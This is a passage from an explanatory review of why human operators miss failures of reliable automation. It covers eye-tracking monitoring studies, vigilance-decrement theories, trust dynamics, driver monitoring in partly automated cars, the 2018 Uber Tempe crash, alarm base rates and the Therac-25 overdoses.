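In a laboratory, researchers control the failure rate and can set the penalty for a miss, so they can try to calculate how often people should ideally check the automation. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to do this for the flight-simulation task of the 1993 experiments. They had already repeated the experiment with 24 people, using an eye tracker to record 30 times a second which part of the screen each person was looking at. As in 1993, people whose automation had constant high reliability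 detected the fewest failures. They also looked at the gauges significantly less than people whose automation had constant low reliability or switched between the two levels.

To find the ideal way to divide looks among the three jobs, Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that a person could make one look per second. They estimated how badly each job would go at different rates of looking. For tracking and fuel management, they had people look at one part of the screen in time with a metronome and measured their performance. The division with the best estimated overall performance was one look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, one at the tracking window every 1.5 seconds and one at the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. Nobody could keep this up, because people also have to look at the keyboard, but it provides a benchmark.

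Surprisingly, the ideal rate of looking at the gauges hardly depended on reliability. It was 0.232 looks per second when the automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions and 0.228 when it corrected 56.25%. This follows largely from the scoring, although it seems to contradict Moray and Inagaki. The model scores misses as a percentage of failures, so missing one failure out of two counts as much as missing half of seven. In the notation above, C goes up as r goes down, and rC stays the same. If each missed failure counted the same however many failures there were, the ideal rate would be lower for the more reliable machine. The volunteers were told only that the three tasks were equally important, which doesn't settle which scoring they should have used.

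By this benchmark, the group whose automation had constant high reliability looked at the gauges too seldom, while the group whose automation varied in reliability did not differ significantly from the ideal. Unexpectedly, the constant-reliability group's monitoring got worse over the first three ten-minute blocks and then improved, and by the eighth block it was comparable with everyone else's. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, because complacency should deepen as people get used to a reliable machine.

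Their conclusion goes somewhat further than the data. The recovery counts against the theory that long experience of a reliable machine steadily erodes monitoring. But for about an hour these people still looked less than the benchmark required, which is what Moray and Inagaki mean by under-sampling. The benchmark is rough, though, because the tracking estimate came from five people and the fuel estimate from three. Most participants in every group also looked too rarely at tracking and too often at fuel, so some distance from the ideal is normal.

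Bagheri and Jamieson also had an explanation for the early lapse that doesn't involve a fixed opinion of the machine. Finding a failure may reward the habit of looking, and people with highly reliable automation get that reward much less often for the same effort. Someone who looks at the gauges every 4.3 seconds looks about 140 times in ten minutes. If the automation fails twice in that time, they find a failure on about one look in 70, compared with one in 20 if it fails seven times.

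Their calculation also implies that a person who checked the gauges at the ideal rate would catch nearly all the malfunctions even without automation. The automation in this task therefore saves her almost no checking, whereas employers usually install automation to free people for other work. Results from this task may exaggerate how unreasonable it is to look away from real automation.

### Looking without seeing

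The high-reliability group's detection rate stayed significantly below everyone else's even after its rate of looking had recovered. If people missed failures only because they looked too rarely, the detection rate should have risen along with the rate of looking.

Other studies give some support to both sides. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced air traffic controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would choose more of their own routes. The controllers had an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid failed to flag one, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. They were professionals doing a version of their own job, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the misses. The result links looking less to missing the conflict, but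 it doesn't show that looking less was a mistake, because nobody had calculated how often an ideal controller would have looked.

In 1997, however, Jacqueline Duley and her colleagues superimposed the automated gauges on the tracking window, where people were already looking to steer. People still missed failures. Steering kept their eyes in the right place, so too few glances at the gauges can hardly explain the misses. They must have been looking at the right spot without attending to the gauges.

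Li and Li, in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, found the same thing in a simulated control tower. They used eye movements to classify 312 misses of a visual warning by 26 people. In 109, the person looked at the warning but failed to see it, and in another 95 the person misinterpreted it. The study used on-screen warnings, not unannounced automation failures, and its purpose was to train software to recognise the different kinds of miss, so the proportions may not match those in real work. But they suggest that an eye tracker alone would be misleading about many misses.

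The cost formula can allow for this. If a look reveals an existing failure with probability p, the operator catches a fraction pW/T of failures, and looking is worthwhile when rCpW is greater than Lc. In the example with a failure every 150 seconds, looking is still worthwhile as long as p is above 0.15. But if p is 0.5, an operator who looks every ten seconds catches only half the failures. She is not complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard, because she looks as often as the original model required. But she may be giving the gauges less attention than they need, which counting her looks would not reveal.

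### How much reliability changes what people do

An ideal observer who treated every miss as equally bad would look less at more reliable machines and miss a larger share of their failures. May, Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1993 that people's detection did fall as the gauge routine became more reliable. But Foroughi and colleagues found that detection barely changed with reliability when participants watched three displays side by side, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Eye tracking showed that participants spread their attention fairly equally across the three.

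The theory recommends looking more often at the less reliable displays, unless misses on the better displays have worse consequences. For the same number of events, a 70% reliable display fails six times as often as a 95% reliable one. By giving the displays equal attention, the participants therefore looked too little at the worst one or too much at the best, which is hard to call complacency about reliable automation. They may not have learned how reliable each display was, or they may have found it easier to scan all three in turn than to remember a different rate for each. In the gauge experiments, each person had only one automated task, so they couldn't compare it with a more or less reliable one.

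When automation is almost perfectly reliable, people often miss its errors. In an experiment by Sibley and colleagues, 73 participants monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, and 67% identified the false alarm.

It is hard to say how many of those misses were mistakes. A person who divides her time equally among three feeds watches the right one only a third of the time, so she would miss about two out of three very brief failures without neglecting anything. That would not excuse missing a target that stayed on the screen long enough for her to look at every feed. Either way, the false alarm result suggests that inattention was part of the problem, since a third of the participants missed an error that the automation had drawn their attention to.

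Participants who caught the failures also looked at the central feed longer and more often. Those who caught the false alarm had a more complex pattern of eye movements in the two minutes around it. Some of this scanning may have resulted from detection rather than led to it, because half of those two minutes came after the failure, and someone who has just noticed an error is likely to start checking other things. To test whether active scanning leads to detection, researchers would have to compare only the eye movements people made before the failure.

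### Trust and the first failure

A correlation between high trust in automation and missed failures can arise because people who miss a failure have no reason to trust the machine less. Sibley and colleagues found that reported trust rose among participants who did not detect the failures and fell among those who did. Researchers have often supposed that operators stop looking because they trust the machine too much, but questionnaires given after a session cannot show whether trust caused a miss or resulted from it.

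People may also monitor automation more or less closely than their trust in it would suggest. A pilot may check a trusted autopilot because the rules require it, and a nurse who distrusts a monitor may be too busy to look at it. Merritt and colleagues treat a person's general tendency towards complacency as similar to trust but distinct from it, and reported trust is at best a weak guide to how closely someone is watching.

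The first-failure effect is the related idea that operators handle the first failure of a previously perfect machine much worse than later ones, because the first one shakes their trust and makes them watch more closely. There is some evidence that failures shake trust. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory test with advice from an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

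A careful statistician would react in a similar way. An operator might at first expect about one failure in ten hours, and give that expectation as much weight as ten hours of watching. After ten quiet hours, her estimate would fall to one failure in 20 hours. A failure would then double it to two in 20 hours, whereas another quiet hour would lower it by only about 5%. When failures are rare, each one carries far more information than each success, so a sharp drop in trust after the first is not necessarily an overreaction.

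Researchers disagree about whether the first failure also improves monitoring. The FAA radar experiment provides only weak evidence that it does. Students with the aid lagged less behind those without it on the aid's second failure than on its first, but mainly because those without it had slowed down. The gauge experiments suggest that the first failure does not improve monitoring. Bagheri and Jamieson's high-reliability group monitored less and less efficiently over the first half-hour, even though the automation failed six times in that period.

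Part of the disagreement may come from counting failures that happened instead of failures that people noticed. A failure that nobody notices cannot lower anyone's trust, and the results of Sibley and colleagues suggest that missed failures are associated with rising trust. An operator who misses the first failure may then watch less closely and become more likely to miss the second. Researchers studying the effect should separate people who noticed the first failure from those who didn't, and ideally tell some of those who didn't what they had missed.

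### Noticing that a machine is getting worse

In the cases discussed so far, the failure rate has stayed fixed or switched between set levels. In practice it can drift as sensors get dirty or conditions change, and an operator who once had good reason to look away may keep doing so after that reason is gone.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, measured how far an aid's reliability has to fall before people report it. Sixty participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. In each of 12 scenarios, they first learned how good the aid was, usually over 60 decisions. They then made 100 more decisions, checking the aid's output each time, and pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse. The aid started at 75% or 90% reliability and lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage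 points without warning.

After 100 decisions, a loss of about 2.5 points was enough for a 50% chance of a report when the aid had started at 75%. When it had started at 90%, the loss had to be about 4.6 points. Shorter periods required much larger losses, of around 10 points after 40 decisions. (The estimates for 20 decisions are above 15 points, but the experiment included no loss larger than 10, so they are extrapolations.)

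It looks as though a good record makes people slow to see a decline. The fitted curves tell a more complicated story. They imply these chances that a typical participant would have reported a decline by the end:

| Actual loss of reliability | Aid started at 75% | Aid started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

A typical participant had a 31% chance of reporting a decline in the less reliable aid even when it had not got worse. Much of the lower threshold therefore reflects a greater readiness to report a decline. People who started with the better aid were more cautious, but they were better at telling a real decline from no change. For a 5-point loss, d′ (the signal detection measure of sensitivity) comes to about 1.5 for the better aid and 1.0 for the other.

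Even an ideal observer would find a small decline in reliability hard to detect. In 100 decisions, an aid that is 90% reliable makes about ten errors, give or take three by chance, and one that is 85% reliable makes about 15. Someone who has seen 13 errors cannot be sure which aid she has, especially when she learned the baseline from only 60 decisions. Missing a small decline over so short a period therefore reflects limited evidence more than inattention. Participants also checked every output and could see the errors for themselves, an advantage most operators don't have. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) describes how people can have trouble even when a robot is only sorting objects into two groups in virtual reality.

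Tan and colleagues recommend that displays show a machine's recent performance and any trend in it, so that people can add up scattered errors instead of dismissing each as bad luck. The display would in effect give the operator an estimate of r. But an aid can't count the faults it fails to detect, so the record has to come from an independent check. For example, a factory could have someone re-inspect one phone in every fifty by hand. If the error rate went up, the operator would then have a reason to look more often.

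## Too little to do: long watches over systems that rarely fail

An operator who knows exactly how often to check a machine may still be unable to keep checking it that often. On a quiet watch, no other task distracts her, but she notices less as hours pass without incident. In the single-failure experiment of 1996, detection fell furthest in the group with the dullest job. One explanation is underload, which means having so little to do that attention becomes hard to sustain. However, people who keep long watches often describe them as tiring and stressful, and some researchers have concluded that the job is too demanding.

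### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe how he reproduced the essentials of the job in a laboratory. A pointer moved around a blank dial in regular jumps, like the second hand of a clock. About 12 times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double jump, which the volunteer had to report. The session lasted two hours.

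Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Many later experiments have found the same pattern, which is called the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that the curve describes groups better than individuals, whose performance rarely declines smoothly.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, whereas urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the subject by Klein and Feltmate (2025). In 1958 Jenkins found that a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline on a similar clock task. A half-hour break gives a tired person time to recover, but a telephone call gives little rest and feedback gives none, which suggests that fatigue is not the only cause of the decline.

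It is also unclear whether people on a long watch lose sensitivity to the signals or only become more cautious about reporting them. Researchers first distinguished between the two in 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they lost sensitivity.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that many apparent losses of sensitivity are really increases in caution. In most modern experiments, people raise almost no false alarms. If they become more cautious, their detections fall but their false alarms can hardly fall further, so the usual formulas show a loss of sensitivity. To test this, the researchers asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. One group also saw a few lures, which were animals without four legs and produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared only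 the targets and the lures, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses are artefacts of this kind, but think rejecting all of them is unwarranted.

Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supports one explanation for the caution. People begin a watch expecting more signals than they will get, then cut back their reports until they report roughly as many signals as occur. Training could produce the same pattern at work. A pilot who has met a failure in every simulator session starts out expecting failures, and after months of uneventful flying she learns that most odd readings mean nothing. She would then miss more failures, even though her caution would be reasonable given how rarely they happen.

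### Three explanations of the decline

According to resource theory, attention draws on a limited supply, and a continuous watch uses it up faster than the watcher can replenish it. The theory predicts that performance declines more steeply when the watch is more demanding. Some experiments have found this, particularly in people short of sleep. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites one in which accuracy fell more over time when people also had to hold locations in memory, as if both tasks drew on the same supply. Hemmerich and colleagues cite others in which memory load made no difference.

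The theory's main difficulty is saying what runs out. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, point out that the brain uses energy at a strikingly constant rate whether a person works or rests, and that a task changes local blood flow by 5% at most. They suggest that the cause may instead be a buildup of load on the connections between brain cells that strengthen with use. A resource theorist can reply that the resource need not be fuel. But until someone can measure it separately from performance, the theory is open to the charge that Dekker and Hollnagel made against complacency, that it only renames the decline.

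According to underload theories, people bored by a monotonous task withdraw effort and carry on mindlessly. Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed a version for driving in which a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the task is light. These theories predict that people will do better on busier or more varied watches. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which they did, but the experiments in which people did worse on busier watches count against these theories. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* notes that early versions, which attributed poor monitoring to low arousal, also failed to explain why people find keeping watch so effortful.

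A third group of researchers thinks attention moves to the watcher's own thoughts. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) describes a simulator study in which Casner and Schooler asked pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. They tended to spend the free time thinking about unrelated matters rather than planning the rest of the flight.

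Gouraud and his colleagues then tested whether people's minds wander because they trust the machine. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018), 16 people supervised an autopilot steering a drone around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes each. The autopilot chose the wrong side 40% of the time in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about where their attention was. Thoughts unrelated to the task made up 30% of the answers in the first ten minutes and 47% in the last ten. Such thoughts were about equally common in both sessions, although people trusted the more reliable autopilot more (3.8 out of 5, against 2.9). Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect of trust, but time on the task clearly mattered more.

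Yet these participants caught about 87% of the errors when there were 27, and 92% when there were five. (The paper assigns these figures to the wrong sessions, which would mean that people caught 23 errors out of five.) An orange circle appeared around an obstacle when the drone came too close, and people had 15 seconds to respond. Mind wandering seems to do little harm when the display marks a failure clearly and people have time to return their attention to the task.

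| Explanation | What should help | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted attention | Rest or an easier watch | A telephone call or feedback can stop the decline |
| Underload and shrinking effort | A busier or more varied watch | Some busier watches go worse, and people find watching stressful |
| Mind wandering | Anything that keeps thoughts on the task | People whose minds often wandered still caught most of the errors |

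Thomson and colleagues combined these ideas in 2015, proposing that the supply of attention stays constant but that minds wander by default, and that the control holding them to a task weakens with time. Hemmerich and colleagues consider this proposal promising but little tested, and they find its account of why control weakens rather abstract. Other researchers put underload and overload at opposite ends of one scale, with the best performance in the middle. In one experiment, performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, although later work has not always reproduced this. If the result is right, extra work would help underloaded operators and harm overloaded ones, which could explain why the experiments seem to contradict each other.

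### Whether the laboratory creates the decline

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argued that the vigilance decrement is "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. In his view, a person told to stare at a dull display for no good reason of her own adapts by giving it less attention. He considered this an appropriate response to bad conditions, and wanted designers to eliminate such jobs instead of blaming the people who do them badly.

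Several findings support him. Elliott, an early critic of vigilance research, wrote that studies closely simulating radar and sonar searches had never found the steep early drop. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which sensitivity did not fall over time among people reading mammograms, where a miss could be fatal. In 2014 Szalma and colleagues moved observers through a realistic three-dimensional scene, and their detection also held steady. For driving, Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic decrement and the tasks used to study drivers' vigilance.

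Hemmerich and colleagues reply that detection also declines in automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring. Klein and Feltmate describe evidence from jumping spiders, whose detection of targets fell from about 57% to 40% over some 12 minutes. Caffeine reduced this decline, which resentment of a pointless assignment is unlikely to explain.

Hancock's argument concerns the cause of the decline, so it matters less for automation than it may seem to. Vigilance still declines when an employer imposes the watch, and supervising a reliable machine is just the sort of imposed watch he had in mind. By 2017, in *On The Nature Of Vigilance*, Hancock himself described vigilance as "alive and growing in importance".

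The complaint about unrealistic signal rates is harder to answer. Mackworth's volunteers had a signal every two and a half minutes on average, whereas a good autopilot may run for months without a failure. This difference probably makes laboratory results too optimistic. The 2017 review by Gouraud and colleagues cites an experiment by Manly and others in which people detected a smaller share of the signals when signals were rarer. Craig's account predicts the same, because people who adjust to the rate of signals will report very little when there are almost none. But researchers can't directly measure a decline over a shift if a failure occurs once in thousands of hours, so they have to stage failures more often than they really occur.

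### Supervising a partly automated car

Partly automated cars are a good test of these ideas because the driver may have nothing to do for long periods and then have to take over without warning. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) asked people to watch for hazards that a simulated car of this kind would not detect. As the drive went on, participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly to those they did detect.

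A follow-up experiment tested whether these drivers had too much to do or too little. Sixty licensed drivers each spent 40 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself at 60 miles per hour along a straight road in fog. They passed cars waiting at intersections, and each car was visible for about a third of a second. About one in 19 stuck out slightly into the driver's lane, and the driver had to press a button on seeing it. A car appeared every two seconds for half of the drivers and every four seconds for the rest. The cars alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others.

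Drivers detected fewer hazards after the first ten minutes, and detection then remained about that low. They also detected fewer when the cars came faster or on an unpredictable side. They rated their workload well above the midpoint of a standard scale and were more distressed at the end than at the beginning. The researchers concluded that overload probably caused the decline.

The experiment shows that greater demand made monitoring worse, but it is weaker evidence for resource theory's prediction that monitoring declines more steeply over time in harder conditions. The fall was 20% in the hardest condition and 6% in the easiest, but with only 15 drivers in each group, the differences in decline were not statistically significant. Ratings of workload and stress also did not differ reliably between conditions, so drivers may have been poor judges of how demanding their watch was.

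The researchers also took an apparent loss of sensitivity as a sign of depleted attention. They measured sensitivity with A′, an alternative to d′. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations by McCarley and colleagues in which A′ falls whenever people become more cautious, even if their true sensitivity stays the same. The drivers did become more cautious, as Craig would expect, because they had practised with hazards nearly twice as common as in the main drive.

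More importantly, the task kept drivers busy. In the faster condition, a driver had to judge 1,200 briefly glimpsed cars in 40 minutes and met 64 hazards. On a quiet motorway, a driver might have nothing to judge for many minutes. The results therefore apply best to supervision that requires constant close inspection, and less well to long stretches of empty road.

Shorter and quieter drives point towards underload. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) had 20 people drive a simulator for five or six minutes at a time, by hand or with partial automation, while pressing a button whenever they heard a high tone. With automation, they rated the drive as less demanding, and the tones produced a smaller P3, an electrical brain wave that researchers use as a sign of how much attention a person gives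 an event. The drives were too short for automation to have exhausted anyone. But the P3 also shrank over the whole session, so a slower process probably contributed too.

The slower process may involve what researchers call passive fatigue, the tiredness that comes from supervising without acting, as distinct from the active fatigue that comes from sustained demanding work. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* (2015), Körber and colleagues used a longer highway simulation to study drivers whose only job was to monitor the system. According to Chong and Baldwin, the drivers' pupils gradually shrank, they reported more mind wandering by the end, and they tended to respond more slowly to sounds.

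Manual driving can be monotonous too, so a decline in vigilance during automated driving is not necessarily caused by the automation. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, note that earlier research had also found declines during manual driving. Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) compared the two directly and gave the result in their title, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*.

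Together, the driving experiments suggest that drivers become less attentive within minutes of handing over the driving, because their job has become lighter, and that their attention declines further as they keep watching. Limiting the length of a shift could reduce only the later decline. To reduce the initial drop, designers would have to give drivers something useful to do or use the automation in fewer situations.

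### When the car does not stop

In most of these experiments, drivers only pressed a button, but Dick de Waard and colleagues (1999) tested whether people would take over the driving. Twenty people drove a simulated car on an automated highway, where the system controlled the distance to the vehicle in front. Measures of activation and mental effort were lower than in manual driving. When the system then failed and the car came dangerously close to the one ahead, only half took back control.

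De Waard and colleagues interpreted the drivers' failures to act as complacency. Low activation, or uncertainty about whether the system was about to correct itself, could also explain them. The sample was small, and drivers in a simulator know they can't be hurt. Even so, ten failures out of 20 suggest a serious problem, because this emergency required little more than braking.

People may fail to act even when they are looking straight at the danger. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars, which Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018. In the experiment, 76 people supervised a highly reliable, partly automated car on a test track for about 30 minutes. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle, either a stationary dummy car or a rubbish bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

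The experimenters had told drivers that the system had limits and that they were responsible for supervising it. The car also reminded drivers to watch the road and keep their hands on the wheel, and they largely did so. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A test track may encourage that expectation, because people assume that experimenters won't let them get hurt. But half an hour of faultless driving by the car on a public road could also lead a driver to expect it to brake.

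These drivers saw the obstacle but waited too long for the machine to act, whereas Mackworth's volunteers did not notice the double jump. Tiredness and wandering thoughts are not needed to explain the drivers' delay. Long, uneventful supervision can therefore impair people's decisions to act as well as their ability to detect problems, and measuring only what they see would miss part of the harm.

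### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while one operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

| Time relative to impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The system first detects Herzberg but does not identify her as a pedestrian |
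| 1.2 seconds before | The system recognises that a collision is imminent, but its design delays any braking for one second |
| About 1 second before | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds before | The system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

The operator looked down for about a third of the drive, and the NTSB found that her mobile phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road. It also judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact.

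The case fits underload better than a gradual loss of vigilance. The operator had almost nothing to do and had been filling the time with her phone all along, so her attention did not slowly fade while she was trying to watch. We cannot know from one crash whether she would also have used her phone while driving by hand, but in an ordinary car she could not have looked down for so much of the trip without drifting out of her lane.

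Uber had also made it harder for the operator to keep watch. It had cut the crew of each test vehicle from two people to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone. A camera in the car recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The NTSB listed inadequate oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber returned to two-person crews and began monitoring operators in real time.

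### Cameras that watch the driver

Many new cars monitor the driver in a similar way. A small infrared camera tracks head position, gaze direction and how far the eyelids are open, and the car sounds a warning if the driver looks away for too long. Since July 2024, European Union rules have required new car models to give such a warning when a driver travelling at 50 kilometres per hour or more looks down for over 3.5 seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car covers 97 metres in that time.

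A warning of this kind might well have saved Herzberg, because the operator was looking at a phone, but it would not have helped the 21 drivers on the Volvo test track who were already looking at the obstacle. That experiment is the clearest evidence on whether alerts restore attention or only gaze. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter still did not understand in time that they had to act.

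Drivers can also learn to satisfy the monitor without paying attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot engaged and received 3,858 attention warnings. About half came while the driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it with enough force for the sensor to register. Drivers soon learned to nudge the wheel when a warning appeared. A camera is harder to satisfy by habit, but a driver can still learn to glance up every three seconds while thinking about a message on her phone.

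Mackworth's results suggest why reminders might have limited effects. Urging his volunteers to pay attention did nothing, but interrupting them helped. A warning chime does both, and drivers who hear it many times a day may come to treat it as just more urging. An alert would be more like the remedies that worked if it gave the driver a real break or told her about a hazard she had just missed.

More ambitious systems would look for signs that a driver has disengaged even though her eyes are on the road. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues looked for such signs in 12 people who supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes (*Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, 2026). The participants had to notice changes in altitude, speed, heading or flap position and judge whether the autopilot had followed a rule. The gaps between changes ranged from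 8 to 92 seconds, and the researchers assumed that people would disengage more during longer gaps.

After a long wait, people moved their eyes less and rested them longer on each spot. They also responded about a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, with about 60% more blinks in the last block than in the first, as estimated by the fitted model. The difference between these patterns suggests that a camera might be able to distinguish a driver whose attention has drifted from one who is getting drowsy. The inattentive driver might need something to do, while the drowsy one needs a rest.

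The behavioural results were less dramatic. Accuracy was about 90% and did not clearly change with the length of the wait or time on the task, and responses did not slow over the session. However, the analysis excluded the roughly one in ten changes that people did not respond to, which may have included the complete misses that matter most for safety.

The eye movements were also a weak guide to what a person would do next. A computer model using eye movements from the six seconds before a change could predict whether the response would be slow or fast at most 56% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers had also left out responses of middling speed, which made the prediction easier. If a car used a model of this quality to warn drivers, and 10 of every 100 responses were slow, it would correctly warn before about 6 of those 10 and needlessly warn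 before about 40 of the other 90. About seven in eight warnings would be false, so drivers would have good reason to ignore them.

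## Poor ergonomics: displays, alarms and working conditions

Drivers who ignore a warning system that is wrong seven times out of eight are responding sensibly to bad equipment. Ergonomics covers so much, from status lights to shift patterns, that an investigator could blame it for almost any missed failure. The claim that poor ergonomics makes people miss failures is easier to test one defect at a time, because each defect causes misses in a different way.

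| Defect | How it leads to a missed failure |
|---|---|
| The display does not show what the automation is really doing | The operator looks in the right place and sees a normal reading |
| A change of mode or a loss of input is hard to notice | The operator goes on using data that are no longer valid |
| Most alarms are false, or too many sound at once | The operator stops checking alarms, or cannot find the one that matters |
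| Shifts are long or badly timed | The operator is too tired to notice a problem or to judge it well |

An operator who checks the equipment as often as she should can still miss a failure in any of these ways.

### Why most alarms can be false

When hazards are rare, most alarms can be false even if the alarm system is accurate. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and the system detects 99% of hazards but also sounds an alarm in 5% of the checks without one. In 100,000 checks, it would sound for 99 of the 100 hazards and for 4,995 of the 99,900 checks without a hazard. Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms, or about 2%, would be true.

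Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, gives the general form:

P(hazard, given an alarm) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of checks in which a hazard is present, s is the share of hazards that the alarm detects, and f is the share of hazard-free checks in which the alarm sounds. Changing one number at a time shows which matters most.

| Change to the example | Share of alarms that are true |
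|---|---|
| None | 1.9% |
| The alarm detects every hazard | 2.0% |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% | 9% |
| The false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.1% | 50% |
| The hazard is present in 1 of 100 checks | 17% |

When hazards are rare, nearly all alarms are false because nothing is wrong in most checks. Only a very low false-alarm rate makes an alarm believable, and making the alarm more sensitive hardly helps.

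Operators can learn this without Bayes' rule. In the original example, there is an even chance that the first 35 alarms will all be false. If each takes five minutes to check, an operator spends on average more than four hours checking for every hazard she finds. Checking is still worthwhile if missing a hazard is more than about 51 times as bad as having to make a check, and in a power station it easily could be. But she notices the time every check takes and may never see the harm that a check prevents.

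Researchers call the result the "cry wolf" effect. In experiments by James Bliss and colleagues in the 1990s, many people responded to about the same share of alarms as were true. An operator who did that here, choosing which alarms to check at random, would check about 100 of the 5,094 alarms and find two of the 100 hazards. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which people supervising a simulated drone complied less with its alerts when many were false.

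Some false alarms are more harmful than others. Madhavan and colleagues found that people trusted an aid less when it made mistakes on easy targets, even if it was perfect on hard ones. Yet Chavaillaz and colleagues found that people in a luggage-screening experiment detected threats more accurately when the aid's false alarms fell on objects that looked quite unlike threats. Smith and colleagues suggest that such errors may help keep people engaged. People may also be able to dismiss an obvious error at a glance, so it takes them little time even if it lowers their trust in the aid.

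Designers can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold, but the system will then miss more hazards. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a mathematical analysis of alarms used alongside a person, finds that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the way the person monitors. The example shows why. With the same underlying sensitivity (a d′ of about 4), a threshold strict enough to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would lower detection from 99% to about 81%. In 100,000 checks, it would produce 181 alarms, 81 of them true. An operator who checked all 181 would find as many hazards as one who checked 82% of the alarms at the original setting, or more than 4,000.

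An alarm that detects fewer hazards can therefore make the whole system safer. But the operator then has to find the other 19 hazards without a prompt, and people are bad at this. Foroughi and colleagues found that participants overlooked an aid's misses far more often than its false alarms.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software engineers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993. Software errors caused the overdoses, but Leveson and Turner also described how little the operators could see.

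The machine often stopped and displayed a short code. Most of these stops posed no danger to the patient, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing one key. A therapist at one clinic said the machine had about 40 dose-rate faults on some days. People who see that many harmless stops soon press the key by habit, much as users of AI tools click through approval prompts.

In March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the radiation therapy machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to the machine described this only as a "dose input 2" error, and the manual did not explain it. The display indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 prescribed units of radiation, but he had received a huge overdose. The operator pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. She could normally see and hear patients from outside the treatment room, but the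 video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient died about five months later.

A similar sequence had happened the year before in Hamilton, Ontario. The display indicated that the patient had received no dose, and the operator tried four more times to give the treatment.

In these cases, the codes did not distinguish lethal faults from trivial ones, and the dose reading was wrong in a direction that made pressing the key seem reasonable. Workload and boredom do not explain these cases well, because watching the console more closely would not have helped. A clearer message would have come too late to prevent the first burst of radiation in Tyler, but it might have prevented the second.

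### Three Mile Island

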